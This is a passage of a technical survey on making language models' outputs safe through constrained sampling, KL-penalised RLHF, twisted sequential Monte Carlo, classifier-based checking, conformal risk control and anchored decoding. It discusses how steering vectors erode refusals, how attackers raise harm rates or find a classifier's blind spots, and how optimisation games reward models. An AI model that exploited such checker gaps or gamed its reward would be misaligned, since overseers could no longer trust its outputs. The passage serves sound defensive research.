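Steering vectors for traits unrelated to safety can also weaken safety training. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering consistently shifts the success rate of attacks, and that the vectors partly overlap with the direction in the hidden state that controls refusals. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more inventive raised the attack success rate by 4.5 percentage points, to 29.8%, while steering it to be more consistent lowered the rate by 4.8 points. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the rate by an average of 10.6 points. Removing a harmful component learned from three other behaviours reduced the increase to 4.7 points, and removing one learned for the sycophancy vector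 itself brought the rate below that of the unsteered model. Developers can therefore partly repair the side effect, but they have to test every vector for it.

### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the model's weights instead of its sampling procedure. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training raises the average reward. Without any restraint, the best possible policy would write only the highest-scoring text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model p, so training maximizes

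E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ p),

where π is the trained model, r is the reward and β sets the size of the penalty.

The optimum is the tilted distribution π*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which is Lu's result with 1/β in place of λ. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the training as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the reward is evidence that updates the original model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the optimum. Taking logarithms of this definition and substituting for r turns the objective into

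β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the objective means making π as close as possible to π*.

This result gives exact conditioning as β goes to zero if the reward is 1 for texts that pass a check and 0 for the rest. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the optimum in this limit concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the original model can produce. With this reward, those answers are the texts that pass, so the limit is the constrained distribution.

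Real training only approximates the optimum. Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) draw answers from the current model, score them and adjust the weights. The divergence they reduce, KL(π ‖ π*), penalizes missing variety only weakly. If the target contains two equally common kinds of answer and the trained model writes only one of them, this divergence is just log 2, or about 0.69, while the reverse divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), is infinite. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards mode collapse, and the KL penalty only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

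Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target and approximating a good target badly. A trained model may behave badly for either reason, and it is impossible to tell which from its answers alone. Training has the advantage that each later answer takes only one ordinary generation.

### Measuring the error with twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define the target distribution explicitly and measure how far a sampler is from it. They train a network to estimate the expected final value of G for each unfinished text. If G is a hard rule, this expected value is h. The estimates, called twist functions, guide both the proposal and the resampling of particles. As with other intermediate functions, errors in them affect how efficiently the method samples but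 do not change the target.

The contrastive training method raises the estimates for the beginnings of texts from the target and lowers them for beginnings that the current estimates favour too much. Exact samples from the target are usually unavailable, so the method approximates them by weighting its own samples with the true G.

Measuring a sampler's error requires the normalizing constant Z. We can compute p(x)·G(x) for a given text, but we must divide it by Z to get the target probability to compare with the sampler's. Sequential Monte Carlo gives an estimate of Z that is correct on average. An underestimate lowers the logarithm more than an equal overestimate raises it, so the average logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on log Z. For an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues place one exact sample from the target among the particles and keep it through every resampling step.

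The refund form from the previous section shows how the bounds work. Masked samples there had a weight of 0.1 with probability 0.8 and a weight of 0.8 with probability 0.2. Z was 0.24, so log Z is −1.43. With one particle, the bounds are

- lower: 0.8 × log 0.1 + 0.2 × log 0.8 = −1.89
- upper: 1/3 × log 0.1 + 2/3 × log 0.8 = −0.92.

The upper bound uses the target's proportions, 1/3 and 2/3. The gap of 0.97 is exactly the sum of the two KL divergences between masking and the constrained distribution. With more particles, the gap shrinks towards zero and is an upper limit on that sum for a text drawn from the weighted particles. A user can therefore measure the remaining error without knowing Z, given one exact sample. If the model usually obeys the safety rule, the first draft that passes is such a sample.

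The main test had a much rarer target. TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters, had to generate ten tokens that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Developers need such samples to find bad behaviour and train it away. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of drafts per success, which puts log Z at roughly −12 to −14. When importance sampling from the unmodified model found no toxic text, its lower bound was about −36, a value set by a tiny constant the researchers added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The wide gap between the two bounds correctly showed that sampling had failed. With the learned twist functions, the bounds nearly met. Using these functions in the proposal as well as in resampling reduced the number of particles required by orders of magnitude.

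A second test used the bounds to compare training methods. The target multiplied the probability of each 20-token story by the classifier's probability that it was toxic, and each method drew single samples without resampling. The first divergence is large if the sampler produces texts that are rare under the target, and the second is large if it rarely produces texts that are common under the target.

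| Method | KL(sampler ‖ target) | KL(target ‖ sampler) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |

PPO came closest to the target by the measure it minimizes, but it missed more of the target than the first two methods did, as expected from a measure that penalizes missing variety only lightly. Even the best value, a KL divergence of 0.98, is not very small, since it guarantees only that the total variation distance is at most 0.70. On a harder task, filling in 15 tokens before a given continuation, the lowest average divergences were 13.3 and 4.9, so no method was close to the target.

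To make these measurements for the toxic stories, Zhao and colleagues spent several hours collecting 2,000 exact samples by rejection. The bounds also require an exact sample for each prompt, because Z differs between prompts. All the tests used small models and short texts, so they give little evidence of how many particles a long answer would need.

### Searching for the failures that training misses

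Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with rare failures because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only after sampling it. If one answer in a million is harmful, a batch of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. A service that answers billions of questions would produce thousands of harmful answers.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses tools from twisted sequential Monte Carlo to find low-reward answers during training. Its method, RePULSe, trains a second model to sample from the current model's distribution tilted towards low reward. RePULSe then lowers the current model's probability of giving the answers the second model finds, alongside ordinary training for high reward. Multiplying out the formulas shows that this extra step acts like a penalty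 that grows exponentially as the reward falls. With a KL penalty, the optimum is therefore still a tilted distribution, but for a reward that penalizes the worst answers more.

The first experiment was small enough to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and a list of mostly swear words defined the bad outputs. PPO and a simpler algorithm reduced the probability of bad outputs quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe continued to reduce it, reaching a much lower level with almost the same average reward.

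The researchers then trained two small chat models, with 135 million and one billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. RePULSe gave a better tradeoff between average performance and the share of very low-reward answers, even though it made half as many updates to the main model for the same number of samples. It also appeared to resist automated attacks better, but that test used only ten prompts.

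RePULSe's advantage depends on how much more ordinary training could improve the model. Weaker KL penalties slow convergence, and with them RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had trained for twice as many passes through the data. A model that is already safe may also give the second model too few failures to learn from. The second model is trained to produce harmful text, so a developer who used RePULSe on a capable system would have to keep the second model from leaking.

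## What is a guarantee worth when a classifier defines harm?

Exact conditioning is exact only relative to its checker. When the checker is a trained classifier, the sampler also returns harmful outputs that the classifier misses. If most of the model's answers to a request are harmful, more than half of the answers the classifier accepts can be harmful, even when it is fairly accurate.

### How many accepted outputs are unsafe?

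Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are really unsafe (the base rate), m the share of unsafe outputs that the checker passes (the miss rate), and f the share of safe outputs that it rejects (the false-alarm rate). Unsafe outputs that pass make up b·m of all outputs, and safe ones that pass make up (1 − b)(1 − f). The unsafe share of accepted outputs is therefore

b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f)).

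The table uses a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| Base rate | Still unsafe, 5% miss rate | Still unsafe, 20% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 4.9% | 17% |
| 96% | 55% | 83% |

Accepting only outputs that pass the checker multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by m/(1 − f), where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. At a 5% miss rate, this factor is about 1/20. If 10% of outputs are unsafe before checking, about 0.6% of accepted outputs are unsafe. If 96% are unsafe before checking, the odds fall from 24 to 1 to slightly above even, and about 55% of accepted outputs are unsafe. Better sampling can't reduce these shares, because rejection sampling, sequential Monte Carlo and the exact h-transform all target the same distribution of accepted outputs. Removing the false alarms would only lower the 55% to 54.5%.

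Attackers can raise the base rate by writing prompts that lead the model towards harm. The 96% in the table is roughly the rate at which Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity from one set of adversarial prompts. Attackers can also raise the miss rate, because the measured rate is only an average over some test set and they can look for a style, language or code in which the classifier misses nearly everything. They can also try repeatedly. Even if only 0.6% of accepted outputs are unsafe, 100 accepted outputs have about a 45% chance of including at least one unsafe output.

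### Strong optimisation seeks out the classifier's mistakes

Conditioning on the classifier's acceptance preserves the relative probabilities of accepted outputs, so it does not favour wrongly accepted outputs over correctly accepted ones, whereas methods that maximize the classifier's score can.

Suppose one in a million of a model's answers is harmful but gets a safety score of 1.0, while the rest are harmless and score 0.9. Conditioning on a score of at least 0.8 leaves the harmful share at one in a million, because every answer passes. Tilting by exp(λ × score) multiplies the weight of harmful answers relative to harmless ones by exp(0.1λ), so harmful answers make up 2.2% of outputs at λ = 100 and 99.8% at λ = 200.

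Following the gradient of the score can be worse, because it can lead to outputs that the model would almost never produce. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) describes how gradient-based optimisation can give images extremely high scores while filling them with high-frequency noise. These images act as adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a classifier's blind spots. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also draws the analogy to adversarial examples, and smooths the reward model before using its gradients. In its example, training on the original reward model raised the target score but made the images worse on other measures, while training on the smoothed model improved all of these measures.

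Reward over-optimisation occurs when a score goes up while the quality it is supposed to measure goes down. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced a way to detect it by scoring the images with reward models that the method did not optimise. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) used this test on DAS, a sequential Monte Carlo method that targets the model's distribution tilted by a reward.

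In one experiment, DAS and a fine-tuning method called SEIKO could each query an aesthetic score only 1,024 times. Both used the results to learn a substitute for the score, with either UCB or bootstrap. SEIKO then fine-tuned the model on the substitute, while DAS sampled from the tilted distribution.

| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (not optimised) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
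| SEIKO, UCB | 6.88 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 6.51 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS, UCB | 6.77 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| DAS, bootstrap | 6.73 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

The target scores are similar, but the fine-tuned models' images score much lower on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. ImageReward may share some errors with the aesthetic score, so this test can miss some over-optimisation.

Sequential Monte Carlo alone did not prevent over-optimisation, which occurred even with 32 particles when the sampler applied the reward at full strength from the first step. Tempering fixed this by starting the reward's strength at zero and raising it gradually, reaching full strength after 30 or 90 steps in two of the versions tested. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both measures. Tempering changes only the intermediate functions, which cancel, so the final target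 is the same with or without it. The over-optimisation must therefore have come from sampling that target badly, probably because early predictions of the clean image are unreliable.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that poor sampling can cause over-optimisation even when the reward has no blind spots. The data are Gaussian, and the reward is minus the squared distance from a point a. Exact guidance needs h, here the expected value of exp(λ × reward), but practical methods often estimate h from very few trial completions.

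With variance 1 and λ = 1, the exact tilt moves the mean two-thirds of the way to *a* and reduces the variance to 0.33. By their formulas, guidance based on one completion per step moves the mean 8% past *a* and reduces the variance to 0.14. Using k completions moves the result by at most a multiple of √(log k), so adding completions corrects the error very slowly. For a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, a schedule that weakens the reward while the outcome is still uncertain removes the error completely, with no extra computation.

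Other remedies keep the samples close to the original model. *MIRA* (2025) attributes over-optimisation to drift from the model's distribution and penalises that drift. People preferred its images to those of existing methods in 80.3% of comparisons. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) searches for varied high-reward samples during generation and then trains the model on them. All these experiments used rewards such as aesthetic quality or human preference, so they are only indirect evidence about safety classifiers.

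### When refusing is better

Exact conditioning always returns an answer, however few of the model's drafts pass the classifier. If someone asks for instructions for building a bomb, the drafts that pass may be vague, cut short, or written in a code that the classifier can't detect. If 96% of drafts are harmful, then with the error rates above only 8.7% pass, and most of those are harmful drafts that the classifier missed.

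A service can instead limit the number of drafts and refuse if none passes. The next table shows the effect of this limit at the 5% miss rate and 2% false-alarm rate, assuming the checker's errors are independent across drafts.

| Drafts allowed | Harmless request refused | Adversarial request (96% base rate) gets an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 13% |
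| 10 | Almost never | 33% |
| No limit | Never | 55% |

With a single draft, the chance of an unsafe answer can't exceed the classifier's miss rate, however often the model writes unsafe drafts. Each further draft is another chance for the classifier to pass a harmful answer. A second draft removes nearly all the mistaken refusals, but later ones add risk with almost no benefit to harmless users. For a request that mostly produces unsafe drafts, a sampler that better approximates the constrained distribution is more dangerous than one that stops early.

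Refusal can also be part of the target distribution. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) mixes the model's distribution with a fixed refusal that has a small probability β and always passes the checker. Conditioning on passing then gives a refusal probability of β/(β + (1 − β)·ρ), where ρ is the model's pass rate. With β = 0.01, the sampler refuses 1% of the time when nearly every answer passes and 91% of the time when one in a thousand does. At the 8.7% pass rate above, it refuses only 10% of the time, so a small β offers little protection when the checker misses many harms.

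A service that either returns the model's single answer or refuses must also refuse a minimum share of requests, even with a perfect classifier. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a share μ of the model's answers is bad and at most a share α of the returned answers may be bad, this minimum is (μ − α)/(1 − α). With a target α of 1%, the service must refuse at least 9% of requests when 10% of answers are bad, and 96% when 96% are bad. Drawing new answers can avoid this limit, but only if the classifier is good enough to tell which of them are safe.

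### Setting the threshold from labelled examples

Conformal risk control chooses a classifier's threshold so that the average harm stays below a limit, even if the classifier is poor. The user collects n prompts, generates an answer to each, and has people label which answers are harmful. An answer counts as a loss of 1 if it is harmful and the service would return it, and 0 otherwise. The method then picks the most permissive threshold at which

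(total loss on the n examples + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With n = 999 and α = 0.05, the service may return at most 49 of the labelled harmful answers. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α if the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new prompt is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The limit is 49 rather than 50, which is 5% of 1,000, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the service also returns a harmful answer to the new prompt.

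This guarantee holds even with a bad classifier, but the threshold must be higher, so the service refuses more often. The guarantee requires that the labels be right and that new prompts come from the same source as the old ones. Attackers violate the second condition by choosing prompts to get past the threshold.

The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration examples and the new prompt (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A service could meet a 5% limit while failing on every prompt about one rare topic and on no others.

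The proof requires the loss never to rise as the threshold gets stricter. That holds when a stricter threshold only turns answers into refusals, but the loss can rise when the service draws a new answer instead. Suppose three drafts pass and only the highest-scoring one is harmful. Raising the threshold to exclude one harmless draft increases the chance of returning the harmful one from 1/3 to 1/2.

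Emmenegger and colleagues solve this by replacing the estimated loss with an upper bound that never rises. They condition the model on a score above the calibrated threshold. The score is the product of another language model's confidence in each claim. In tests on biographies and mathematics problems, the method kept false claims within its target, and its answers were more useful than those of an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from finished texts. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a more general solution, which requires only that the chosen threshold be stable when the calibration data change slightly.

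Kotte measured how often such guarantees are available and how easily they fail, using six open models on extraction, question answering and classification, not harmful content. At strict targets, the best of three statistical tests could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, mainly because the models' base error was too high. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the base error exceeded the target, the error rate with the threshold was still above the target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that kept adjusting the threshold during use failed just as often.

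### C-SafeGen: certifying the classifier's own score

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2025) applies similar statistics to safety. Its sampler writes one claim at a time, each roughly a sentence long. After each claim, a safety classifier scores the text so far. If the score is too low, the sampler deletes the latest claim and writes another. If it keeps failing, it perturbs the model's stored internal state to produce more varied attempts.

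To certify the sampler, the user runs it on a set of calibration prompts and averages the risk scores. A standard inequality then gives an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence. For example, if 300 prompts all have a risk of zero, the bound at 95% confidence is 1%. If their average risk is 5% instead, the bound is just under 9%. The theorem's proof bounds only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set, although the theorem appears to bound the risk of each output.

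A more serious limitation is that the risk is the classifier's own estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe. The same classifier steers the sampler and grades the result, so any kind of harm it misses does not affect the certificate. Human labels, as in conformal risk control, would remove this circularity. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the classifier's quality and coverage, and that new user queries or attacks may compromise it.

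The tests used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text optimised to break the model's safety training. All the settings certified for an average risk of 0.10 stayed below that level. With ShieldGemma-9B as the classifier, the method had the lowest average risk of the six compared. It took under five seconds per answer, while choosing the safest of ten complete answers took over 40. The results show that the method efficiently produces answers its classifier rates as low-risk, but nobody judged how many of the answers were really harmful.

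Kang and colleagues also state that, without the disturbances, their sampler draws exactly from the constrained distribution. This is incorrect, because rewriting only the latest claim has the same bias as local masking. In the earlier five-bit example, the valid strings are 00000 and anything that starts with 1. If each bit is a claim, the sampler accepts a first 0 and then rewrites every later 1. It therefore returns 00000 half the time instead of 1/17 of the time. The proof leaves out the rescaling that each rewrite causes. For safety, this means that after a bad opening the sampler keeps retrying the next sentence until one passes, when it should abandon the opening.

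### Anchored Decoding: staying close to a safe model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, February 2026) avoids the checker. It aims to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted books by combining a capable "risky" model with a weaker "safe" one that has seen only public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method samples from the distribution closest to the risky model whose KL divergence from the safe model stays within a budget. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Divergences at successive steps add up, so the divergence over the whole text is at most the total budget K.

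This bound holds for every prompt, including prompts unlike earlier ones. Its guarantee about a bad output depends on the probability q that the safe model gives to that output. A standard inequality limits the output's probability under the combined sampler to (K + log 2)/log(1/q). If the safe model gives each token in a 200-token passage from a novel a 5% chance, log(1/q) is about 600. He and colleagues tested budgets from 0.1 to 20 per token, or K from 20 to 4,000 for this passage. The chance of copying the passage is at most 3.5% at K = 20 and 34% at K = 200, and the bound guarantees nothing from about K = 600.

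They also derive a worst-case version, in which no text may become more than e^K times as likely as it is under the safe model. At K = 200, this makes copying the whole passage practically impossible. In tests at the same level of protection, this version produced text that was more fluent but less factually accurate.

The main tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The comparison below pairs Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. For the two combined methods, it shows the best results among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between the risky and safe models.

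| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, an earlier two-model method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone. He and colleagues caution that the bound does not establish that an output is legal and is meaningful only if the safe model's training data are free of protected text.

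They suggest that the same approach could enforce safety policies, but the bound is much weaker for harms that can be expressed in few words or in many different ways. If the safe model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times, log(1/q) is only 6.9, so neither version guarantees anything at K = 20, the smallest budget tested. An attacker could also look for prompts that make the safe model more likely to give a harmful answer, which would raise q and weaken the bound further.
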